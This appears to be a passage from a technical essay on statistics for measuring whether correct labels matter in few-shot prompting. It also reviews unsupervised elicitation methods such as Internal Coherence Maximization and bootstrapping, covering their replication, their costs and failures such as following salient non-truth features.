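Suppose a model scores 65% with gold labels, 62% with random labels and 50% with no demonstrations. Gold labels add 15 points over zero-shot and random labels add 12, so random labels recover 80% of the gain and the effect ratio is 0.2. If a better zero-shot template scores 60%, random labels recover only 2 of 5 points, or 40%. If it scores 64%, random labels lose 2 points while gold labels add 1, so the share is −200%. The difference between gold and random labels is 3 points in all three cases.

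Something similar happened with the Gender dataset, in which a model judges whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) reported about 65% for zero-shot prompting and 80% with gold labels. Shrivastava and colleagues remeasured both and got about 75% and 78%, which shrank the gap from 15 points to 3. A prompt that scored 70% would recover 33% of the gap by the first pair of figures and −167% by the second. Shrivastava and colleagues suspected differences in prompt format but weren't sure of the reason. The original study had already used a highly optimised zero-shot prompt.

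On this dataset, random labels did significantly worse than no demonstrations, so the share of the gap they recovered is negative. The post's headline claim that random labels recover 53 to 93% of the gap can therefore apply only to its other datasets.

### What clipping hides

Yoo and colleagues clip their ratio to the range 0 to 1. The table applies the formula to five results from their paper. Scores are accuracies in percent.

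| Model and dataset | Zero-shot | Random | Gold | Gold-random gap | Ratio | Clipped ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, question types (TREC) | 21.6 | 28.1 | 49.2 | 21.2 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-J, film reviews (SST-2) | 75.5 | 53.6 | 90.3 | 36.7 | 2.48 | 1 |
| GPT-J, entailment (RTE) | 52.7 | 51.1 | 53.7 | 2.7 | 2.64 | 1 |
| GPT-J, paraphrase (MRPC) | 68.4 | 43.5 | 59.7 | 16.2 | −1.87 | 0 |
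| GPT-NeoX, pronouns (WNLI) | 56.3 | 51.8 | 44.8 | −7.0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Film reviews and entailment both end up with a ratio of 1, although random labels lowered the score by 37 points on film reviews and by fewer than 3 on entailment. On film reviews, clipping also hides the fact that random labels scored 22 points below the zero-shot prompt. On paraphrase, gold labels beat random ones by 16 points, but both scored below the zero-shot prompt, so the denominator is negative and clipping reduces a large label effect to zero.

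Clipping the ratio doesn't catch cases where the numerator and denominator are both negative. With GPT-NeoX on WNLI, gold labels did worse than both random labels and no demonstrations, yet the ratio is 0.61, which looks ordinary. A reader who saw only the ratio would think that correct labels had helped.

### Small denominators and averages of ratios

When the denominator is close to zero, a very small change in a score can change the ratio greatly. In the worked example with a zero-shot score of 64%, the share recovered was −200%. If the gold score were half a point higher and the zero-shot score half a point lower, the share would be −75%. With both changes reversed, it would be undefined because the denominator would be zero.

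Averaging over datasets doesn't fix this, because a few extreme ratios can dominate the average. For GPT-J, the paper gives usable scores for 16 of its 17 datasets. (The printed row for the remaining one is identical to the row for a medical dataset, presumably by mistake.) Over those 16, the average gold-random gap is 18.7 points and the average gain from gold labels is 20.6, which gives an effect ratio of 0.91. But the average of the 16 separate ratios is only 0.53, or 0.54 after clipping, which changes 7 of them. So the same scores imply that random labels recover 9% of the gain from gold labels by the first method and about 47% by the second. Much of the difference comes from MRPC and hate_speech18, which have gaps of about 16 points and negative ratios.

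The same problem occurs in other fields. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) finds that when the evidence in the denominator disappears, a ratio becomes undefined but a difference can still be interpreted. The paper therefore uses the difference as its main measure and keeps the ratio for ranking results within a study. This approach seems right for label effects too. Reports should give the gap in points first, with the zero-shot, random-label and gold-label scores beside it so that readers can calculate any ratio they want.

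The raw scores also show why a denominator is small, whereas the ratio can be the same whatever the cause. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which concerns predictions from a model's internal states, distinguishes a floor that rises towards the ceiling from a ceiling that falls towards the floor. In its example, the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09 while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. In a few-shot test, a raised floor means the model already does the task well without demonstrations, while a lowered ceiling means even correct demonstrations don't get it to do the task.

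### Four comparison points

Each comparison point answers a different question. GPT-J's results on MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, make the differences plain.

| Comparison point | What a comparison with it tests | Value on MRPC |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | whether the model beats blind guessing | 50.0 |
| Majority class | whether it beats always giving the most common answer | 68.4 |
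| Zero-shot | whether demonstrations add anything to the bare query | 68.4 |
| Gold labels | how much a prompt loses when its labels are wrong | 59.7 |

With gold labels, GPT-J scored 10 points above chance but 9 points below a baseline that always gives the same answer. Reporting only the comparison with chance would suggest that the model could do the task.

Chance accuracy doesn't depend on how common each class is. Someone who tosses a coin for every item gets half of them right on average, even if 90% belong to one class. The score from always predicting the majority class rises with that class's share of the items, so on an unbalanced dataset it is higher than chance. Yoo and colleagues include the majority-class score as an indicator of how well in-context learning is working.

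GPT-J's zero-shot macro-F1 on MRPC is 40.6, exactly the score for always giving the more common answer. On 6 of the 16 datasets, its zero-shot accuracy and macro-F1 match those of a constant answer. A "gain over zero-shot" on those datasets is therefore a gain over a constant answer, and its size depends mostly on which answer the model favoured and how common that answer was.

The gold-label score is a useful reference but not an upper limit. Other demonstrations, a longer prompt or further training may score higher, and noise can put another condition above it. On MRPC, GPT-J scored 62.1% with shuffled labels. If the prompt contains retrieved examples similar to the query, a vote among their labels is also worth comparing against.

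### A weak zero-shot score may be a format problem

A model with no demonstrations may be able to classify a text correctly but fail to give the answer in the required form. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score of 52.5 on a balanced four-class task with no demonstrations, and that the score rose sharply with one. The paper calls the first score only marginally above chance, which is odd because chance on this task is 25. Its main interpretation is still plausible, that the model could already classify the texts and needed an example to show it how to answer.

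A demonstration with a random label shows the format as well as one with a correct label. If format explains the weak zero-shot score, random labels will recover most of the gap between zero-shot and correct-label scores, whatever the model does with the labels. A high share recovered may then reflect the zero-shot prompt more than the model's use of the input-label mapping.

The number of demonstrations also affects the denominator, which is the gain from gold-labeled demonstrations over zero-shot. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.5 with no demonstrations, 82.5 with one and 89.7 with eight, so the gain was −2 points with one and about +5 with eight.

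The filter that extracts answers from a model's text can have an even larger effect. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only this filter on a set of school mathematics problems, and measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% with the model's output unchanged. This was a small exploratory test with one model on one task, but a filter that rejects more zero-shot answers than few-shot ones can create a large false gain from demonstrations.

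Long and colleagues found that as the number of classes increases, more of the benefit of demonstrations comes from showing the model which labels are allowed. On tasks with many classes, a bare zero-shot prompt will therefore tend to look worse, and demonstrations with random labels will tend to recover more of the benefit.

Counting how many zero-shot answers are valid labels helps separate format from knowledge. So does adding a second zero-shot prompt that describes the task and lists the labels. If this second prompt scores nearly as well as the few-shot prompts, the demonstrations mostly served as instructions.

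*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that on two mathematics benchmarks, even improved demonstrations gave strong models little or no advantage over zero-shot prompting. Both ratios are useless in such cases because they divide by the gain from demonstrations, which is zero or close to it, but the gold-random gap is still meaningful.

### When gold labels barely beat guessing

GPT-J performed at about chance in every condition when deciding whether two medical questions mean the same thing. It scored 49.5% with no demonstrations, 50.4% with random labels and 50.9% with gold labels. Random labels therefore recovered about 60% of the gain from gold labels, which looks unexceptional, but the difference between gold and random labels was only about half a point, or 3 of the 610 test questions.

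Before interpreting a small gap between gold-label and random-label scores, a researcher should check that the gold-label score clearly beats both chance and the majority-class baseline. When the gold-label score comes from the best of several prompts, ordinary chance is too low a baseline.

### The best of several guessers

Researchers often try many prompts on the same test items and report the best score. On a task with two labels, the best of many random guessers would also score above 50%, so Yauney and Mimno propose comparing the best of t prompts with the best of t random guessers.

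Suppose a test has n items with m possible labels each. A guesser gets each item right with probability p = 1/m. The number of correct guesses, X, follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = (n choose k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick which k items are right. Write F(k) for the probability of getting at most k right, which is the sum of these terms from 0 to k.

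Now take t independent guessers. The best of them gets at most k right only if every one of them does, and the probability of that is F(k)ᵗ. The probability that the best gets exactly k right is what remains after subtracting the probability that it gets at most k − 1. Averaging over all values of k gives the maximum random baseline:

baseline = (1/n) · Σ k · [F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ], summed from k = 1 to n

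For example, suppose two guessers each answer two yes-or-no items. Here F(0) = 1/4, F(1) = 3/4 and F(2) = 1. The better score is 0 with probability 1/16, 1 with probability 9/16 − 1/16 = 8/16, and 2 with probability 1 − 9/16 = 7/16. The better score therefore averages 1.375 out of 2, or 69%, although each guesser alone averages 50%.

On 100 two-way items, the best of 10 random guessers averages 57.5% accuracy. The effect shrinks quickly as the test grows. With 1,000 items, more than 10,000 guessers are needed to reach the same accuracy. With a single guesser, the formula gives the ordinary chance accuracy of 1/m.

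Random guessing gets at least 60 of 100 two-way items right about 3% of the time. The best of 10 independent guessers does so about 25% of the time, so a score of 60% from the best of 10 prompts is weak evidence of any ability.

Yauney and Mimno applied the maximum random baseline to six models with about 7 billion parameters, on 16 tasks with one, two or four demonstrations. They compressed the models to 4 bits per weight to make the test harder, used at most 200 items per task, and kept the best score from up to 200 sets of demonstrations. Of the 288 best scores, 255 beat ordinary chance, but 56 of those (22%) fell below the maximum random baseline. Without compression, the share was 15.8%. The failures clustered in a few difficult tasks, such as identifying languages and spotting logical fallacies. On many other tasks, the two baselines agreed every time.

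Larger test sets and searches over fewer prompts are safer. In a reanalysis of other researchers' results, 3.3% and 6.0% of the above-chance scores failed in two sets of experiments with 10 prompts each, and 9.8% failed in a study that searched 320 templates on 1,000 items per task.

They also tested whether beating the baseline predicts performance on new items. They chose the best prompt on three quarters of each task and tried it on the rest. Of the prompts that had beaten the maximum baseline, 92% also beat chance on the new items, compared with 81% of those that had beaten the ordinary baseline. But the stricter maximum baseline rejected about a fifth of the prompts that did beat chance on new items, while the ordinary one rejected 2%.

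The formula assumes that the guessers are independent and choose evenly among the labels. One model tends to make similar mistakes across 200 prompts, so luck may raise its best score less than it would raise the best score of 200 independent guessers. But on an unbalanced test, a model that always gives the most common label can easily beat the maximum random baseline, so the majority-class score is still necessary.

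To use the baseline, a reader needs to know how many prompts the researchers tried. Yauney and Mimno looked at 20 randomly chosen conference papers on in-context learning from 2023. In three of them, the researchers said they had reported the best score over several prompts, and only one of those three papers included the number of prompts tried.

### Choosing gold and random prompts with equal effort

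Choosing the best-scoring prompt can distort the gold-random gap even when both scores are far above chance. Suppose that labels make no difference and that scores vary between sets of demonstrations with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 10 sets will then score, on average, nearly 8 points above the mean. A researcher who compares the best of 10 gold-label prompts with a single random-label prompt should expect a gap of that size from selection alone. This is about three times the average drop that Min and colleagues reported for classification in 2022.

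Choosing a set of demonstrations by its gold-label score and then randomising its labels is also unfair, though less obviously. The set was selected for working well with gold labels, and part of that advantage may disappear when the labels are randomised.

Searching over random labels creates the opposite problem. With four demonstrations and two classes, each draw has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the gold labels, so 200 draws will almost certainly include a correctly labelled prompt. Even with 16 demonstrations, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 200 draws has 13 or more correct labels. A researcher who keeps the draw that scores highest on the validation items is using those items' gold labels to put correct labels back into the prompt.

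The simplest fair design is to average over templates and sets of demonstrations fixed in advance, without selecting prompts. If the study is about the best achievable prompts, both conditions should get the same candidate templates and demonstrations, the same number of tries and the same validation items. The researcher should then draw fresh random labels for the chosen random-label prompt and run both prompts on new queries. If the zero-shot score is used in a denominator, the zero-shot prompt should get as many tries as the others.

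### Comparing answers query by query

Researchers normally run the gold-label and random-label prompts on the same queries, and the analysis should use that. Take the running example, with scores of 65% and 62%, and suppose it comes from 1,000 queries:

| | Right with random labels | Wrong with random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Right with gold labels | 590 | 60 |
| Wrong with gold labels | 30 | 320 |

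If the two scores came from different sets of queries, the standard error of the 3-point gap would be about 2.2 points, and the gap could easily be luck. But most queries had the same outcome under both prompts and contribute nothing to the gap. Write b for the 60 queries that only the gold-label prompt got right, c for the 30 that only the random-label prompt got right, and n for the total. The gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

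√[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / √n

which here is 0.9 points. The gap is now more than three standard errors from zero.

McNemar's test uses the same table. If labels made no difference, each of the 90 queries with different outcomes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 would happen about twice in 1,000 tries. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use a one-sided version to detect damage from compressing a model. They calculate that ignoring the pairing would typically overstate the error by a factor of about 2.2. Because random labels sometimes help, a two-sided test is better for measuring their effect.

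Pairing also lets a researcher estimate how many queries to collect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through an example in which detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 969 questions. Detecting a 1-point difference would take nine times as many. Miller also notes that questions about the same passage aren't independent. On one reading test, accounting for this tripled the standard error.

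### Intervals over label draws

The test on 1,000 queries compares one gold-label prompt with one random-label prompt, so it doesn't measure how much results vary between label draws. Adding more queries doesn't remove that variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that confidence intervals that ignore the choice of prompt are too narrow for the same reason.

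To include that uncertainty, a researcher can treat each label draw as one observation. Suppose five draws, each with its own set of demonstrations, give gold-random gaps of 1, 5, 2, 7 and 0 points. The mean is 3, and the standard error over draws is 1.3. Because five observations give only a rough estimate of the spread, the 95% interval should use the multiplier from the t distribution, 2.78. The interval then runs from −0.6 to 6.6 points, which includes zero. The usual multiplier of 1.96 would give 0.4 to 5.6, which excludes it. With three draws, the number of seeds that Min and colleagues used for GPT-3, the t multiplier would be 4.30.

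Resampling the draws doesn't solve this problem. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that when data come in a few groups, the usual methods for grouped data, including resampling whole groups, underestimate the error. An evaluation with five label draws has only five groups, even if each draw comes with 1,000 answers.

*Prompt-Anchored Residual Adaptation for Biomedical Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a better design for a related problem, adapting image models with a few labelled examples. The researchers test every method on the same 20 draws of examples, balanced across classes. If a method involves randomness of its own, they average three runs within each draw, so the number of observations stays at 20. They also report the average result on the worst four draws. A similar figure for random labels would show how badly a model can do with an unlucky set.

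It is also a mistake to look only at the spread between draws, because repeated runs on the same questions don't measure how much a score depends on which questions are in the test (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). One of the entailment datasets in Yoo and colleagues' study has 56 test items. At 50% accuracy, the standard error from the choice of items alone is 6.7 points, however many seeds the researchers run. Averaging over repeated runs and comparing models question by question help most when used together. Wang estimates that, on a programming test with 164 problems, doing both reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

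The same methods work for other outcomes, such as log likelihood, which often reveals a label effect with fewer queries than accuracy does.

### An uncertain gap and a demonstrated absence

The interval from −0.6 to 6.6 points includes both zero and a 6-point effect, so the five draws don't establish whether labels matter. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore not enough by itself to conclude that the model ignores its labels.

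To show that an effect is negligible, a researcher has to set in advance a margin below which it counts as negligible, and then show that the gap between gold and random labels is within that margin. The standard method is a pair of one-sided tests. For a margin of 2 points, one test has to rule out a gap of 2 or more in favour of gold labels, and the other a gap of 2 or more in favour of random labels. If both succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −2 and 2.

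Singh gives a formula for the number of queries this takes when the true gap is zero and the researcher wants an 80% chance of success:

n = [(1.645 + 0.842) · √d / margin]²

d is the share of queries with different outcomes under the two prompts. In the running example d is 0.09, so a margin of 2 points requires about 1,400 queries and a margin of 1 point about 5,600. Both margins require more queries if the true gap isn't zero. The formula also covers only one pair of prompts, so it doesn't include the additional variation between label draws.

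Singh's example compares two compressed versions of a model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their scores differed by only 0.58 points, but on 17.66% of the problems, one was right and the other wrong. At that rate of disagreement, showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems. In a larger collection of comparisons, 145 pairs of models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those pairs the two models got different items right. Equal scores with gold and random labels can also hide changed answers, so a report should give the number of changed answers as well as the gap in scores.

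A gap can also be real but negligible. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, found statistically detectable differences between the two languages for four models, but none was above 4.8 points, well inside the paper's margin of 10. That margin would be too wide to be useful for random labels, because much of the dispute since 2022 has been about smaller average effects. A defensible margin depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to pay for correct labels could set it at the smallest improvement worth the cost.

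Researchers who don't want to choose a margin can report the smallest one their data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in its tests of whether models can report on their own computation. For the five label draws, that margin is 3 + 2.13 × 1.3, or about 5.8 points.

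## Random-label prompts as a baseline for eliciting knowledge without labels

The comparisons so far assume that gold labels exist, at least for the reference prompt, but for some questions nobody can supply them. For example, a reviewer may be unable to tell which of two long proofs is sound, and a model trained on that reviewer's verdicts can learn the reviewer's mistakes. Unsupervised elicitation tries to draw out a base model's existing knowledge about such questions without using trusted labels. To test a method, researchers pick a task that does have gold labels, hide them from the method and use them only to score its answers.

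Random-label prompts meet this condition and make a useful baseline. If a complicated method does no better than random-label prompts, its extra steps have not improved the results.

Early work looked for knowledge in a model's internal states. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for a direction in those states along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, CCS beat zero-shot prompting by 4% on average. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) found that such methods seem to pick up whatever feature of the internal states is most prominent, which may be whether a statement agrees with a character in the prompt rather than whether it is true.

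### Internal Coherence Maximization, step by step

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* takes a different approach. Its algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model. It gives each labelled set D a score:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures mutual predictability. For each example, the algorithm puts all the other examples in the prompt with their current labels and takes the log probability of the example's own label, then sums these to get P(D). I(D) counts pairs of labels that contradict each other, such as "True" for two different answers to one maths problem. The weight α starts at 50.

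When the four film reviews are labelled Negative, Positive, Negative, Positive, a model can easily predict each label from the other three. Swapping the labels of one good and one bad review makes all four harder to predict. But labelling every review "Positive" also scores well, because after three Positives the model gives a fourth a high probability. The consistency term is meant to block this solution, and it does so when the data include claims that can't both be true, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A".

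With n examples and two labels there are 2ⁿ possible labellings, far too many to try, so the algorithm builds one up gradually:

1. It picks a few examples, typically eight, labels them at random and resolves any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, favouring ones with a logical connection to examples that already have labels. It can also return to a labelled example and correct it.
3. It gives this example the label that the model finds most probable, using the rest of the labelled set as demonstrations.
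4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the highest score.
5. It keeps the change if U has risen. If U has changed by a negative amount Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat. Suppose a new label has a probability of 0.9 and leaves the other labels' probabilities unchanged. It lowers U by 5.3, since 50 × log 0.9 = −5.3. With the published settings, the algorithm would keep it 59% of the time at the first step but less than 2% of the time at the thousandth. Late in the search, the algorithm usually keeps a new label only if the label makes other labels easier to predict.

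The model therefore chooses its first label using something very close to a random-label prompt with eight demonstrations. Wen and colleagues cite the 2022 random-label study to support this start. The model performed close to guessing when it started with no examples, and the search often got stuck when it started with random labels on the whole dataset. Wen and colleagues also tried other starts on one dataset, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Gold labels gave about the same average accuracy as random ones, with slightly less variation between runs. Starting with only wrong labels lowered accuracy moderately, though on a balanced two-label task, eight coin flips have only a 1 in 256 chance of producing that start.

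In the final results, Llama 3.1 models did nearly as well with labels from ICM as with gold labels. They scored 77.0% with ICM labels and 78.1% with gold labels at judging solutions to maths problems, and 90.9% and 92.0% at judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Zero-shot scores on these tasks were 48% and 60%.

Wen and colleagues tested whether other labels of similar accuracy would work as well as those from ICM. They randomly corrupted gold labels to match the accuracy of the ICM labels, then used each set in many-shot prompts. The ICM labels did substantially better, probably because even their errors fit the model's own understanding of the task. So two sets of labels with the same number of errors can have quite different effects, depending on which examples are wrong.

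The study's baselines did not include a plain random-label prompt. ICM benefits from random-label demonstrations at its first step and a zero-shot prompt doesn't, so a comparison between the two counts that benefit as part of the search's effect.

### Random labels alone on the same datasets

Shrivastava and colleagues added the missing baseline in January 2026. They used the same four datasets and two base models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B for the maths problems and Llama 3.1 70B for the rest. The model had to mark each claim true or false. For the demonstrations, they drew random training examples and labelled half of them True and half False at random.

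| Dataset | What the model judges | Result with random labels | Result with gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | which of two replies is more helpful and harmless | within 1 point of gold after one example | about the same |
| GSM8K | whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct | about 61% with 4 examples, 10 points above zero-shot | up to about 68% with 16 examples |
| TruthfulQA | whether an answer is true or a common misconception | about 13 points above zero-shot with 4 examples | higher than with random labels |
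| Gender | which of two blog posts a man wrote | significantly below the zero-shot score of about 75% | about 78% |

On Alpaca, a prompt with a single randomly labelled demonstration scored nearly as well as one full of correctly labelled demonstrations. The model could evidently already compare the replies, and needed an example only to recognise the task or see the answer format. Raising Alpaca accuracy from the zero-shot score to the gold-label score is therefore weak evidence for a method.

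GSM8K is a better test. Accuracy with random labels levelled off at about 61%, while accuracy with gold labels kept rising up to 16 examples. The gap of about 7 points makes it possible to tell whether a method's labels are better than random. TruthfulQA also leaves some room for improvement over random labels.

The Gender task is the most interesting of the four because the original study used it to test abilities beyond human level. Five human annotators scored about 60% on it, and ICM scored about 80%. If the zero-shot score is about 75%, as Shrivastava and colleagues measured, the model was already far more accurate than the annotators without any elicitation method, and ICM accounts for only the last few points.

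These results show that a good score on Alpaca, and to some extent on the other datasets, is weak evidence for ICM, but they don't show that ICM is useless. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that coming close to gold-label performance on datasets like Alpaca and GSM8K is "not a very high bar", at least when the gold-label model learns from fewer than 3,000 labelled examples.

### What the 53 to 93% compares

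The post's headline figure, which leaves out the Gender task, is that random labels recover 53 to 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and many-shot prompting with gold labels. The random-label prompts behind this figure had two demonstrations, while the gold-label prompts had many, so part of the remaining gap may come from having fewer examples rather than from wrong labels. On GSM8K, for example, random labels gained 10 of the 17 points between the zero-shot score and the best gold-label score, or 59%. If a prompt with four gold-label examples scored 64%, four random-label examples would recover 10 of the 13 points between the zero-shot score and that score, or 77%.

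The headline figure therefore probably understates how close random labels come to gold labels in prompts of equal length. It is a fair measure of how much of the benefit of a large labelled set a person can get without labelling any data, but not of how much the labels matter. Measuring that would require both prompts to use the same demonstration inputs.

Two-example prompts are also an unusually easy test of random labels. With one True and one False label on examples from a balanced dataset, a quarter of the prompts have both labels right by luck, and another quarter have both wrong. Two labels leave little room for the misleading patterns that can build up over 16 or 32 random labels. On GSM8K, however, four random labels did slightly better than the score in the summary, if the 61% cap is the best score reached, so using two examples did not inflate the baseline there.

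Balance may also have helped. The researchers could guarantee equal numbers of True and False labels without seeing any gold labels, but this matched the true frequencies only because the datasets were roughly balanced. Drawing each label independently gave similar results, which suggests that exact balance within a prompt wasn't essential. These four datasets can't show whether balance in the dataset itself matters.

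### Bootstrapping from the model's own answers

Shrivastava and colleagues tested ICM's ingredients separately to find out what else in it was useful. The most useful were logical consistency and bootstrapping, which uses the model's predictions from one round as the demonstration labels in the next.

The researchers first collect the model's zero-shot predictions on a random part of the training set. They pick eight of these examples, four that the model labelled True and four that it labelled False, and use them as demonstrations for labelling a new batch. The new predictions then serve as labels in a prompt with 128 demonstrations, which the model uses to answer the test questions. Starting from random-label prompts instead of zero-shot ones made little difference.

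Bootstrapping added nothing on Alpaca, where random labels were already about as good as gold ones. On TruthfulQA, each round moved the score closer to the gold-label score. On GSM8K, the score took at least two rounds to improve much. The zero-shot score there was only about 51%, so the first round's labels were probably little better than chance, and the model could produce useful labels only after demonstrations had raised its accuracy.

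On the Gender task, random labels lowered accuracy, but one round of bootstrapping was enough to match gold labels. Both prompts used blog posts from the same dataset and the same label words, and they differed mainly in which label went with which post. So the labels affected the model's answers on this task, even though gold labels beat the zero-shot score by only about 3 points.

Using only the model's most confident predictions as demonstrations helped on TruthfulQA after one round, but over several rounds it was not much better than ordinary bootstrapping.

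The consistency method uses the links between examples to assign labels. On Alpaca, the model scores both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", and the method labels the higher-scoring claim True. On GSM8K, if the model favours True for the highest-scoring solution to a problem, the method labels that solution True, along with every other solution that has the same numerical answer. It labels all other solutions to that problem False. Bootstrapping with consistency recovered 83 to 100% of the gap between zero-shot and many-shot gold prompting.

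The TruthfulQA part of that result needs a caveat because the method used information from the gold labels. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule they took from the ICM study defines two answers to a question as consistent if they get the same label exactly when their gold labels match. The method therefore learns which answers share a gold label, though it never sees whether an answer is true. In one example, four answers name four different cities as the largest in Europe that isn't a seat of national government, and all four have the same gold label. They can't all be true, so a method that knows they share a label can infer that they are all false. This information wouldn't be available on a task without gold labels.

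The two studies disagree about why ICM works. Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the most important part of the score. Shrivastava and colleagues got comparable results without calculating it, though they note that bootstrapping may increase it indirectly, because the model chooses each new label to fit the existing ones. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) could reconcile these views, because it treats ICM and repeated bootstrapping as two ways of searching for the set of answers that is most coherent under the pretrained model. On that account, the pretrained model acts as a prior that helps to the extent that it resembles the process that generated the data.

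Bootstrapping also takes much less compute. ICM runs the model on every labelled example each time it considers a new label, so labelling n examples takes at least about n²/2 runs, or roughly 33,000 for 256 examples. With the 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end chips, that took hours. Bootstrapping with up to 128 demonstrations labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce the ICM results. With the official code and original settings, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the Gender task, it peaked at about 65% and gradually fell to 60%. Stopping the search at its peak would require gold labels to identify that point. The researchers therefore compared their baselines with the published ICM scores, which came from prompts with a stray trailing space, so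 the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

### Training on the labels

Both studies also trained models on the labels. In Shrivastava and colleagues' version, the model labels 512 examples, trains on them, and labels the next 512 with its updated weights, going through the training set three times. Training on labels from random-label prompts recovered 62 to 96% of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on gold labels, compared with 91 to 99% for consistent bootstrapping. On Alpaca and GSM8K, even training on zero-shot predictions came close to gold-label training once the researchers had made the predictions consistent.

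These figures are for training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, training on gold labels gained roughly 10 more points. The methods without gold labels gained less, and in most cases nothing. Some collapsed to 50 to 55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Labelling the whole set once before training prevented the collapse, but the extra examples still didn't help.

The researchers' explanation is that a large set of gold labels teaches the model something new, whereas the model's own labels can only draw out what it already knows. A small training set thus makes unsupervised methods look better by lowering the score they have to match. ICM might also fall behind gold labels on a larger set, but Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test that.

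ICM also has a version for larger jobs, which Wen and colleagues used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. This version starts from the model's own predictions instead of eight random labels, so the result is not evidence that random labels work as a starting point.

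### When something else is easier to notice than the truth

In Pan and colleagues' terms, all these methods rely on task recognition. Without trusted labels, a prompt can't teach the model a mapping that it doesn't already favour. Wen and colleagues showed this with a task that defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because models have no existing tendency to rate a poem higher for mentioning the sun.

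A worse problem arises when the model recognises the wrong task. Canavan and colleagues tested this in 2026, with random-label prompts as one of the baselines. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one correct and one incorrect, and asked which was better. In one version, they added to the prompt that a professor favoured one of the answers, but the favoured answer was right only half the time.

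Gold labels in the demonstrations would help here because they contradict the rule "agree with the professor" whenever the professor is wrong, which is in about half of the examples. Random labels contradict that rule about as often as they contradict the rule "choose the correct solution", so they don't favor either one. The model has to rely on the wording of the question and its own default tendencies.

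Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when the prompt included the professor's opinion. Adding odd punctuation to one solution lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and rewriting one in a different tense lowered it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the loss depends on how salient the feature is to the model.

Two other datasets had naturally occurring competing features. One contained political statements that varied in truth and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the answers from every method except one group of internal probes matched the statement's political leaning better than its truth. The other dataset contained comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods' answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexual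 explicitness, or better.

Bootstrapped prompting was the exception on the news comments. This is a little surprising because, if the first round of labels follows the wrong feature, one would expect later rounds to reinforce that mistake. On the political statements, bootstrapped prompting still failed after repeated rounds.

### Rare cases and questions without a factual answer

Canavan and colleagues also varied the balance of the training data. In their most realistic task, spotting malicious sequences of computer commands, the training set was 50%, 99% or 100% safe. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one (0.5 for guessing).

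When 99% or 100% of the training data was safe, no method scored above 0.75 except a probe trained on labelled examples of a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers. The imbalance can't affect this probe because it isn't trained on the command data. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

If every training example is safe, a random-label prompt still labels about half of them suspicious. In a gold-label prompt, all the demonstrations would have the same label, which could easily push its accuracy below that of the random-label prompt. AUROC avoids part of this problem because it is unaffected by any preference for one answer that is the same for all queries.

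Canavan and colleagues' *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a blog post about the same experiments, reports that unsupervised methods did poorly on the command data even when it was balanced, partly because of noticeable features such as length. On the maths problems, by contrast, many of these methods performed well despite imbalance. Some probes did at least as well when trained only on incorrect solutions as when trained on a balanced set.

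The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no factually correct answer. An ideal method would be confident about the maths and undecided about the politics. The researchers calculated a relative confidence:

relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores)

where the denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of the two kinds of question. The result is 50% if the model's scores for both kinds have the same distribution, and it approaches 100% if all the political scores sit at the average maths score. If the political scores had the same average and half the spread, it would be 80%. No method without gold labels for the task reached 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

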